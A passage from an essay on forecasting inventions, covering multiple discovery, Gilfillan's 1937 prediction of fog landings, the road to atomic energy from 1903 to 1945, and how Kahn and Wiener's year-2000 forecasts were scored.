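If 20 groups each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 88% of the time and at least two succeed 61% of the time, so about 69% of solved problems have more than one solver. With only two equally able groups, at least one succeeds 19% of the time and both succeed 1% of the time, so only about 5% of solved problems have more than one solver. These figures assume that the groups are independent, but real groups are not fully independent, since a missing material can stop all of them at once.

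Merton understood that this limits when a discovery can be called "inevitable". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so they do not know how many scientists a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. He worried that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" might prevent the discovery. In the example, cutting the number of groups from 20 to two would reduce the chance that at least one finds a solution from 88% to 19%.

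These figures also bear on Rescher's claim that more important innovations are less predictable. Duplicates seem to be more common among important inventions, at least when people can see the importance beforehand, as Clancy also concludes. Rescher may still be right about discoveries whose importance became clear only later. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, but he did not calculate a separate rate for them.

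### Similar inventions and familiar parts

One objection to such lists is that they may count loosely similar things as the same. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the term by a "similar" theory, form, model or invention, which allows loose matches. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both built steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. Lilienfeld's amplifier and the first Bell Labs transistor also worked on different principles. Such pairs are poor evidence that people could have described the particular device in advance, but good evidence that they could have predicted some device for the job, since two different routes led to one.

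Also, some apparent duplicates are copies. Thomas Hancock developed his process for vulcanizing rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's product. Potter tried to exclude derivative work and counted a description only if it included a mechanism that might have worked, but he admits that many of his decisions were judgment calls. Even if half of his 72 cases were mistakes, the rate would be 19%, several times what Clancy found for ordinary research.

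A common explanation for duplicate inventions is that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. Potter thinks that people working on the same problem draw on the same materials and techniques, so they arrive at similar solutions. Once inventors understood electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, turn motors and make light. If most inventions are combinations like these, most resemble MacIntyre's flying machine, and somebody could in principle describe them as soon as the parts exist.

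Even when all the parts of an invention are known, nobody may combine them for a long time. The maser, a microwave amplifier that led to the laser, is an example. Its scientific and technical predecessors were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, cited in a passage by Potter that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes. One reason for such delays is the number of possible combinations. A thousand known parts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, nearly all of them useless. A forecaster who understands every part still has to guess which combination is worth describing. Go programmers were in this position before AlphaGo. So missing concepts are less of an obstacle when an invention recombines known parts, but the forecaster still has little evidence for choosing among the combinations.

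### How early, and for whom

MacIntyre's larger aim was to show that social science cannot work like natural science. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he argued that scientific explanation needs a kind of predictability that social matters lack. Morrison rejected this position, which would leave no room for a social science, in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972). In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), Charles Taylor agreed with much of it but thought the argument did not need to mention unpredictability. He traced unpredictability to the way people's interpretations of themselves help to make up social events.

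The philosopher Alex Rosenberg gives prediction more weight. In *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction* (1993), he holds that additions to scientific knowledge should pass tests of predictive success. Inventions make such tests harder for social scientists, as the failure of Malthus's forecast suggests, but a forecast of what an invention will do, and by when, can still be tested this way.

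Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects three arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle. They concern the hidden workings of organisations, mathematical chaos, and laws that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of individuals. None of them is about invention, so he does not refute MacIntyre. But he accepts rough forecasts of which developments are likely as real predictions, and functional forecasts are usually of this kind.

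One of Lohse's examples also shows why we should be wary of calling a prediction impossible "in principle". In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that nobody could deduce the properties of a new chemical compound, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its ingredients. Chemists at the time had to make a compound to learn its properties. Within a few years physicists had begun to apply quantum mechanics to chemical bonds, and chemists could then predict some of these properties at least approximately. Broad had good reason to think that chemists in 1925 couldn't make such predictions, but not that no chemist ever could.

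What people can describe also depends on where they are. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and ideas known on one side could remain unknown on the other for decades. Clancy retells the case of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. An American forecaster who consulted every available expert would have put the solution in P(U), even though a Soviet forecaster could have described the methods.

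Each invention has an earliest date at which someone with the right knowledge could have described it, and usually a later date at which most experts could. The evidence therefore does not support a single line between inventions that people can describe in advance and inventions that they cannot. The time between a first description and a working device also varies so much that the order in which inventions are described is a poor guide to the order in which they are built. A forecaster searching the patent files in 1930 could have found a forerunner of the transistor but nothing about nuclear fission, which physicists recognized only at the end of 1938. Yet a fission reactor was running five years before Bell Labs had a working transistor.

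## The 1937 forecast that aircraft would land in fog

A forecaster who cannot tell which of several ideas will work first does not have to choose among them. In 1937 the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan (1889–1987) predicted that inventors would solve one of the worst problems in aviation, landing in fog, but he did not predict which method would succeed. He based his forecast on how many different methods inventors were trying.

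His forecast was part of *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report by the National Resources Committee, a planning body of the US government. William Ogburn, who had co-written the 1922 list of duplicate discoveries, directed the research. He was used to large official surveys, having run President Hoover's committee on social trends from 1930 to 1933, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). The report ran to 450,000 words, and Time's *Whither Technology?* noted that President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac. The committee wanted officials to study new inventions before they affected society. A mechanical cotton picker, for example, might put millions of Southern field workers out of work.

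Gilfillan wrote the chapter on predicting inventions. He had written a master's thesis on successful prophecies as early as 1920 (Ballandonne 2017, *On Geniuses and Heroes*). Gilfillan thought that inventions grow by small additions to earlier work, much as species evolve. If so, a forecaster can watch a problem and the many people working on it without guessing who will have the crucial idea. Robert Merton praised this theory in 1936 but later criticized its determinist tone and put more weight on lucky accidents. His objection applies more strongly to a forecast of one particular invention than to the forecast about fog, which didn't depend on any single accident because many people were trying many methods.

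### Different inventions for the same job

Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for the US Congress, wrote that inventors tend to pursue the same goal at about the same time, some by identical methods and some by "unlike but also feasible" ones. He called devices that work differently but do the same job **equivalent inventions**. James Watt, for instance, wanted to use a crank in his steam engine, but somebody had already patented the idea. He devised a set of gears to do the same work, then dropped the gears when the crank patent expired.

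Equivalent inventions support a functional forecast better than duplicates do, because a flaw in one need not affect the others. If ten teams build the same device and it has a fatal flaw, all ten fail.

Gilfillan compared hiring inventors to insurance. One inventor may fail or come up with something useful that nobody asked for. A laboratory that has several hundred inventors working on many problems can average out these chances, so its gains become "predictable in value if not fully in nature". An insurer likewise expects a certain number of fires without knowing which houses will burn.

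Gilfillan was less careful when he estimated how often inventors duplicate each other's work. About two-thirds of attempts to patent something ended before an application, 43% of the rest failed at the Patent Office, and courts threw out about 48% of the patents they ruled on. He multiplied what he took to be the survival rates and concluded that around 91% of inventions were duplicates, at least in their early stages. But many of these ideas failed because they were too obvious to patent, even if nobody else had made them. By a figure he quotes himself, only about 1% of patents led to a lawsuit, so the courts' rulings are a poor guide to the rest. The studies of ordinary research that Clancy collected found far lower rates of duplication. Gilfillan's argument about fog doesn't depend on the 91% figure, because anybody could count the methods that inventors were trying.

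### The methods people were trying

An aeroplane has to keep moving forward to stay in the air, so a pilot landing in fog cannot stop partway down to check the plane's position. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* points out that misjudging the runway by even a few feet can be disastrous.

Some inventors tried to help pilots locate the ground. According to a recollection in The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners*, experimenters in Britain hung a stick below a flying boat to measure its height and trigger the landing controls. They also moored a balloon above the fog to help with the approach. In America, researchers experimented with highly sensitive altimeters and with radio signals that the pilot could hear.

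Other inventors wanted to give the pilot a picture. John Hays Hammond Jr., an American radio inventor, proposed a system with three radio compass stations, a television transmitter and a very accurate model of the airport. Time described it as a way for the pilot to "see" the hidden field. Another inventor was working on a camera that took infrared photographs and showed them, some seconds late, on a screen near the instruments.

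Other proposals aimed to remove the fog, including one to make it settle by electrical discharge. Rowe (1929), in *Flying and Landing in Fog*, suggested instead that a satisfactory helicopter, which does not need forward speed to stay up, would reduce fog from a grave danger to an inconvenience.

Radio beams were further along than most of these ideas. Engineers at the US Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, developed a system in which one beam marked the line of the runway and a second, curved beam marked the path down to the ground. Pilots could judge the remaining distance from two radio beacons, one 2,000 feet from the runway and one at its end. In 1931 a pilot used the system to make the first blind landing guided by radio alone, according to *Beam Me Down Scotty*, by the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare.

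### When the forecast came true

Six years before the report appeared, a pilot had landed without seeing the ground, using the method that later became standard. James Doolittle had done it even earlier, in 1929, with a safety man watching from an open cockpit, and Albert Hegenberger did it alone in 1932. Gilfillan was therefore predicting something new only if "land in fog" meant something more demanding, such as a service that airlines could rely on.

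The forecast was still some way from coming true. Time, describing a landing system developed by United Air Lines, said that none of the many methods tried since 1932 had been satisfactory enough for commercial use. United's system combined an automatic pilot with a radio landing beam from 1933 and used no new principle. The New Zealand Herald's *Aircraft Invention* (1937) reported that in August 1937, two months after the date on the report, US Army officials announced that they had perfected a device for landing aircraft automatically in fog or darkness, but withheld the details. A 1938 article on RF Cafe, a website that reprints old radio magazines, still called both the Army's method and United's experimental.

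Eddy (1931), a retired naval officer writing in a radio magazine, had been much more confident. He wrote that the Bureau of Standards now had its landing beam and that all airports would "shortly" become visible even in fog. Eddy named the right method but expected it far too soon, unlike Hsu, who got the date right for Go but not the method. Airliners did not begin to land automatically with passengers aboard until the mid-1960s. Depending on the test, one could date success anywhere from 1929 to the 1960s. Gilfillan's forecast was right on any of these dates, partly because it committed him to so little.

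Radio beams became the basis of the standard instrument landing system. Microwave and satellite systems have since replaced or supplemented it in many places, according to the modern introduction to Radio-Craft's *"Air-Track" System of Blind Landing* (1937). Radar also helped pilots land. In 1935 Robert Watson-Watt had suggested to a British government committee on air defence that radio waves could detect enemy aircraft, according to Physics World. After the war, a controller on the ground could follow an approaching aircraft on radar and tell the pilot how to steer. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, called radar a very valuable aid to navigation in fog in his radio talk *R-A-D-A-R*.

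Anyone listing methods in 1937 could have included landing beams, which magazines had been describing for years. The beams' success, like AlphaGo's, therefore does not test whether a forecaster can allow for a method nobody has thought of. Radar comes closer to testing this, because military secrecy hid it from most civilians, who would have had to count it as part of P(U). But the engineers working on radar already knew the method, and the forecast would have come true without it.

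### Many weak chances and one shared obstacle

Gilfillan's reasoning can be put in numbers with the formula used earlier for independent groups of inventors, this time counting methods. Suppose that there are 25 independent methods and that each has a 10% chance of working by a certain date. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so

P(at least one works) = 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

No single method is likely to work. If all 25 are equally promising, each one's chance of being the first to succeed is 93% divided by 25, or less than 4%. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain that aircraft would land in fog, even though any given guess about the method would almost certainly be wrong.

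The same assumptions give a 73% chance that two or more methods work. If Gilfillan is right, such problems should usually end up with several solutions, and the fog problem did. Besides radio beams and radar, British airfields used a cruder method during the Second World War, burning petrol beside the runways to clear the fog.

The 93% chance that at least one method succeeds depends heavily on the 10% chance assumed for each, which is hard to estimate for a method that has never worked. If each method has only a 2% chance, the 93% falls to 40%.

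Independence is a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a common obstacle blocks every method, and that otherwise each method has its 10% chance as before. Then

P(at least one works) = 0.7 × (1 − 0.9²⁵) ≈ 65%.

Some of this drop occurs because each method's overall chance of working falls from 10% to 7%. But even if the methods were good enough to keep that chance at 10%, the total probability would rise only to about 69%. Adding more methods does not help much either, because they would all face the same obstacle, and the probability could never exceed 70% no matter how many there were.

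Fog flying once had an obstacle of this kind. *Flying Blind* explains that in the 1920s a pilot who lost sight of the ground and the horizon would almost certainly lose control, go into a spiral dive and crash, and at first no one knew why. Clearing the fog would have avoided this problem, but most of the other methods would have failed together, since even a radio beam to the runway is useless to a pilot who cannot keep the aircraft level. By 1938 airlines were using automatic pilots, which flew more steadily than humans, on about 1,000 aircraft. Much of the shared risk had therefore gone by the time Gilfillan made his forecast. A forecaster counting research routes in AI would also have to ask whether they share an obstacle, such as a need for the same scarce computing power.

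The argument also depends on people continuing to try. Airlines lost business whenever fog closed an airport, and armed forces wanted to fly in any weather, so both paid for research. When the need is urgent enough, a sponsor can even have researchers pursue additional methods. Gilfillan gives the example of uranium, where researchers started on five ways of making it explosive and carried three through. But a need does not always attract money. He complained in 1964 that the most fundamental civilian inventions got almost no early support, because they took so long to develop that the original patents expired before anyone could profit. A functional forecast is therefore most reliable when somebody is paying for the work, the methods are numerous and reasonably promising, and they do not all depend on the same unsolved problem.

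### The report's thirteen inventions

The committee also picked 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used" and asked for an immediate study of their effects. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) printed the list, but with "synthetic fiber" in place of the committee's synthetic rubber.

| Invention | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Replaced most hand picking in the United States by 1970 |
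| Air conditioning | Became common in American homes and offices after the war |
| Plastics | Became one of the main industrial materials |
| Photoelectric cell | Came into routine use in doors, counters and alarms |
| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Sold widely as rayon, but nylon and polyester later overtook them |
| Synthetic rubber | Became essential in 1942, after Japan cut off most natural rubber |
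| Prefabricated houses | Never displaced ordinary building in the United States |
| Television | Reached most American homes by the mid-1950s |
| Facsimile transmission | Failed as a way to print newspapers at home, but spread through offices in the 1980s |
| Automobile trailers | Grew into the mobile-home industry |
| Gasoline from coal | Mattered in wartime Germany and later in South Africa, but little in the United States |
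| Steep-flight aircraft | Helicopters succeeded and autogyros mostly did not |
| Tray agriculture (crops grown in tanks of nutrient solution) | Supplied some greenhouse vegetables but remained a small part of farming |

This is a respectable record. At least six of the 13 inventions (the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber and television) were in wide use within about 20 years, and several others found a smaller market. The record is hard to score, though, because the committee wrote only that the inventions "may" spread and did not define "soon" or "widely". Later lists are easier to score. For example, Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred forecasts from 1967 and judged fewer than half of them good and timely.

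The 13 forecasts also differed in kind from Gilfillan's, because the inventions already existed in some form. European companies, for example, were already selling gasoline made from coal. The committee was predicting how far known inventions would spread, which depends as much on price and habit as on engineering. In a 1947 article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn was still unsure whether newspapers sent by radio and printed at home would find much use. People already had a cheap alternative, a newspaper that came by mail or messenger. Equivalent inventions thus make it more likely that somebody will meet a need, but less likely that any particular invention will spread. In 1964 Gilfillan still listed the home radio newspaper among the neglected fundamental inventions, along with the helicopter, the prefabricated house and soilless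 farming.

The 13 inventions that the committee's experts thought most urgent to study did not include nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet engines or computers, all of which changed the world within a generation. The experts may not have overlooked these four, since the list was a short selection from a 388-page report.

People had already described much of what three of these inventions needed. Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930 and ran one on a test bench in April 1937. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould produced a bacteria-killing substance, which he called penicillin. Alan Turing's 1936 paper described a machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. A well-read committee could have listed all three, but it lacked a good reason to rank them above trailers and tray agriculture. Nuclear energy was harder to foresee in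 any detail, because physicists had not yet recognized fission.

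## Atomic energy from 1903 to 1945

The 1937 committee left nuclear energy off its list, although people had been predicting atomic power and atomic weapons for more than thirty years. They knew that atoms held the energy, but nobody knew how to release it, and some of the best physicists of the time doubted that anyone ever would.

### A store of energy that nobody could open

Evidence that atoms hold large stores of energy came from radioactivity. In 1902 Ernest Rutherford, a New Zealand physicist then working in Montreal, and the chemist Frederick Soddy proposed that radioactive atoms disintegrate into atoms of other elements (see Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat coming from radium. One gram gave off about 100 calories an hour, enough to melt its own weight of ice, and showed no sign of running down.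 Rutherford and Soddy calculated that radioactive change must release at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change in the same amount of matter, and perhaps a million times as much. They saw no reason to think that only radioactive elements held so much energy.

In 1904 Soddy told an audience of British military engineers that whoever controlled the release of atomic energy would have a weapon capable of destroying the earth. In a 1915 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Atomic Energy Quotes*, he imagined giving anyone who wanted it "a private sun of his own". H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on one of Soddy's books. His characters learn to induce radioactivity in 1933, run industry on atomic energy, and then destroy the world's great cities with atomic bombs. The bombs contain an invented element called carolinum, are thrown by hand from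 aircraft, and go on exploding for weeks.

Radium was good evidence that the energy existed, but not that anyone could control it. Heat, cold and pressure did not change how fast radium decayed, and half of any sample would still be there after 1,600 years. In a 1921 speech, the physicist Owen Richardson was careful to say that people would have an "illimitable" supply of power *if* they could intensify and control atomic energy, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921).

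### What Millikan and Rutherford denied

The American physicist Robert Millikan thought that atomic energy could not become a useful source of power. In *Available Energy* (1928), he used Einstein's equation E = mc², which implies that a nuclear change can release energy only if the products have less mass than the starting material. From Francis Aston's measurements of atomic masses, he concluded that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by emitting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Such elements make up more than 99% of all matter. He therefore called the hope of getting power by disintegrating them "a childish Utopian dream" and the fear that some scientist would blow up the globe "a foolish bugaboo". Radioactive elements did release energy, but he considered them "necessarily negligible in quantity". In 1930, responding to fears that Frederick Soddy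 had raised in *Science and Life* (1920), Millikan still thought it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap.

Millikan was right about the common elements, since breaking up oxygen or iron takes energy, but he was wrong about the rare ones. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and splitting every atom in a kilogram of its lighter form would release as much energy as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal. He had also considered only one way for a nucleus to break. The trend in Aston's masses implied that a very heavy nucleus would release far more energy by splitting into two medium-sized pieces, but Millikan did not do that calculation.

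Rutherford gave the more famous denial on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. In his laboratory John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with fast protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), far more than the proton had carried. But at 250,000 volts only something like one proton in a billion caused a split, so the energy returned for each unit spent was about

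(10⁻⁹ × 17,000,000) / 250,000 ≈ 0.00000007.

According to The Times, as reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

Reports differ on how much Rutherford denied. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in Nature, includes the phrase "the merest moonshine" but no calculation. The cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran under the heading "A theory exploded". Another version limits the remark to the means and knowledge of the day, whereas Rutherford's biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as saying of commercial atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". Bombarding lithium with protons is still a hopeless source of power, but Eve's version is a forecast that no method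 would ever work, and a reactor disproved it in 1942.

Rutherford may not have believed his own remark. *Advent calendar #23* summarizes the argument of the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and talked the prospect down to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid of what the atom's energy might do. He had already sounded doubtful in a 1920s interview quoted in *The Power of the Atom*, but that could reflect either sincere doubt or the same wish to discourage the idea. If Jenkin is right, people who cite the remark as a failed forecast are mistaken, because Rutherford didn't mean it as a sincere prediction.

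### One neutron in, two out

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about the speech in the newspapers. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how to get around the problem, though historians dispute the exact timing. The scheme works like this:

1. A neutron enters a nucleus. It has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it as it would a proton.
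2. The nucleus breaks up, releasing energy and two or more new neutrons.
3. Each new neutron may break another nucleus, escape from the material, or disappear into a nucleus that does not break.
4. If the neutrons from each break cause more than one further break on average, the reaction grows by itself.

Let ν be the number of neutrons that each break releases, and *p* the chance that any one of them causes another break. The number of breaks is then multiplied in each generation by

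*k* = ν*p*.

If ν is 2, the reaction grows only when *p* is above one half. A larger lump raises *p*, because neutrons appear throughout its volume but escape only through its surface. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1. If *k* were 2, about 80 doublings would split nearly every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

Rutherford's calculation no longer applied, because Szilard's chain reaction would need outside energy only to produce the neutrons that started it, whereas Rutherford's experimenters had to supply energy to every proton.

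Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934. In an amendment that July, quoted by the Nuclear Museum (2014), he wrote that if the material were thicker than a critical value, "I can produce an explosion". He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also sent some pages of Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst of Britain's General Electric Company. In the covering letter (Szilard, 1934), he suggested that writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than scientists. He wrote that the physicists had conclusive arguments that new sources of energy could not be created "at present", but he was not sure "whether they do not miss the point".

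### Five years without the right element

Szilard could describe the reaction but could not name an element in which it would happen. His first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavier than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so it seemed that very little energy would be needed to split it. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium was in fact stable. In 1934 Szilard and six colleagues used X-rays to measure how much energy it took to knock a neutron out of beryllium. Szilard explains in *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard* that it took between 1.5 and 2 million electronvolts, and that this result helped persuade the physicist Hans Bethe to correct the helium figure.

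The final text of Szilard's patent also relied on clusters of two or four neutrons, which could not have produced a chain reaction. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, but only as examples of elements known to be unstable because they emit alpha particles, which is not what makes a chain reaction possible. Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements one by one but could not get support. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck "with such fantastic ideas in England". Indium looked promising for a while because it showed more kinds of radioactivity than its two isotopes (forms of the element with different masses) seemed to allow. In 1938 Szilard found an explanation that did not involve a chain reaction. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

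In 1934, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome and split it without knowing it. He found new radioactive substances. His group checked that one of them was not uranium or any of several slightly lighter elements, and concluded that it was probably element 93, heavier than any element found in nature. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that year that he should have ruled out all the known elements, since the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She therefore had the concept of fission and could state it in terms any physicist understood. But she did not test it experimentally, and physicists ignored her because they had only ever seen small fragments come off a nucleus.

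In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products as barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. They sent their paper on 22 December, the day after Szilard's letter to the Admiralty. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had split in two, and Frisch named the process fission. Niels Bohr took the news to America in January, and by October physicists had published almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

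A chain reaction still depended on ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that fission released enough neutrons and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Szilard had already told the Admiralty to ignore his letter when he and Walter Zinn measured about two fast neutrons per fission in March 1939. Groups under Fermi and Frédéric Joliot independently found that fission released neutrons.

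A reactor now looked possible, but a bomb did not. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons, and only 0.71% uranium-235, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. In 1939 Francis Perrin had estimated a critical mass of some 40 tonnes for ordinary uranium oxide, too heavy for any aircraft. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams for pure uranium-235. They had greatly overestimated how readily a neutron splits the nucleus, and the true figure for a bare sphere is about eighty times higher, around 50 kilograms. An aircraft can carry that too, so their conclusion that a bomb was feasible still held. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945.

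### How early each part could be forecast

| What somebody could state | From | Years before the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms hold a vast store of energy | 1903 | 42 |
| Somebody may learn to release it as a weapon | 1904 | 41 |
| A neutron chain reaction would release it | 1933 | 12 |
| Uranium may break into large pieces | 1934 | 11 |
| Uranium does break, and gives off spare neutrons | 1939 | 6 |
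| A bomb of pure uranium-235 would be small enough to carry | 1940 | 5 |

For four decades people could describe what atomic energy would do, but they could describe a method that would work, with evidence for it, only in the last few of those years. The first reactor ran less than four years after the discovery of fission. In the autumn of 1938, even Szilard, who had spent five years looking for a method, could not have made a content forecast good enough to guide an engineer.

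Even so, Soddy should not have been confident. The fog problem had many possible solutions, so inventors could fail with most of them and still succeed. Releasing atomic energy through fission depended on how many neutrons each fission produced, which no amount of effort could change. If uranium had released 0.9 neutrons per fission instead of more than two, the atom would have held just as much energy, but this way of releasing it would have failed. In 1914 the reasonable forecast was that atomic energy might come and would matter enormously if it did.

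The denials should not have lowered that forecast much. Before fission, experts could judge only the methods they knew, and those methods looked equally bad whether or not a better one was about to appear. Suppose that leading physicists would dismiss atomic power with a probability of 90% if it were more than ten years away, and 70% if it were closer than that. A forecaster who started at 10% for arrival within ten years and then heard the dismissal should move to

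(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever experts would say nearly the same thing in both cases. A denial deserves more weight if it rests on a law that covers every method. Millikan mentioned such a law in the same address, the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out a whole class of perpetual-motion machines. His argument about atomic energy covered only the common elements, and Rutherford's calculation covered only bombardment with protons.

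### The hope that missed its dates

People tell this story because the forecast came true. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, few people would remember Wells's bombs, and Rutherford's remark would seem like ordinary good sense. If twenty such hopes each had a 10% chance of success, about two would succeed, and people would retell those two. The case shows that people can make a functional forecast decades before they know the method, but estimating how often such forecasts succeed requires a list of forecasts written down before the outcomes were known.

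Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, is the obvious comparison. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist presiding over the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. He had better grounds for this forecast than Soddy had for his speculations. The sun runs on fusion, physicists knew which fuels to use, and the United States had already set off a hydrogen bomb. In January 1958 Cockcroft, whose proton experiments had prompted the moonshine remark, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion. He was wrong, and his team withdrew the claim within months.

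No power station ran on fusion in 1975 or in 2025. In December 2022, a laboratory in California got more energy from a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to the target, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

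## Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Their list is the best-known set of forecasts for checking how often people foresee inventions. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, whose work went into the book.

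Kahn and Wiener's predictions differ in what they specify. They predict that people will hibernate for months or years without specifying a method, which makes this a functional forecast. Another entry names a method, nuclear explosives, and several uses for it, including excavation and mining. They also predict cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" (optical fibres), which could come true even if all three suggestions failed. "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" is easy to check. "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" is so broad that a new kind of exercise class would fulfil it.

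Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each entry one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out that Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every entry on the main list was likelier than every entry on the second, each had a probability above 83%, and more than 83 of the hundred should have come true. Kahn and Wiener may not have separated the lists so strictly, and they denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. But even at 65% each,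 a low reading of "very likely", about 65 should have come true.

### Scoring the list

Kahn and Wiener got about 45 of their hundred predictions right, according to Richard Albright's 2002 review. Albright asked eight people with scientific experience in industry or universities to rate each prediction independently, from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. Albright counted a prediction as right if its average rating was 2 or lower.

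This cut-off can give odd results. If seven of the eight judges gave an entry a 2 and the other gave it a 3, it averaged 2.125 and failed, although seven judges thought it had happened. If four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it averaged 2 and passed. Still, other people who checked the book got similar totals. The futurist Andy Hines judged that 49% of the same hundred entries had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) checked 32 forecasts from the book, not all of them about technology, and counted 12 (37.5%) as successes.

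Albright's judges differed greatly over how many entries had come true, and the results also varied widely between fields. The Bell Labs summary of Albright's work, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), groups the entries into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80% of the entries were correct. In each of the other eight, the figure was 50% or less:

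- infrastructure and transportation
- health and humans
- materials
- defense
- aerospace
- biotechnology and agriculture
- environment
- lifestyle

Albright attributes the exception to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Lower costs made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute, which kept the trends going. On this account, Kahn and Wiener predicted computing well because they could rely on continued improvement without knowing how engineers would achieve it.

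### Other collections, other rules

Forecasts commonly come true a little under half the time. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

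The economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that in 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) analysed 300 forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

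Fye and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, though experts may simply have chosen safer events. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were the most accurate about timing.

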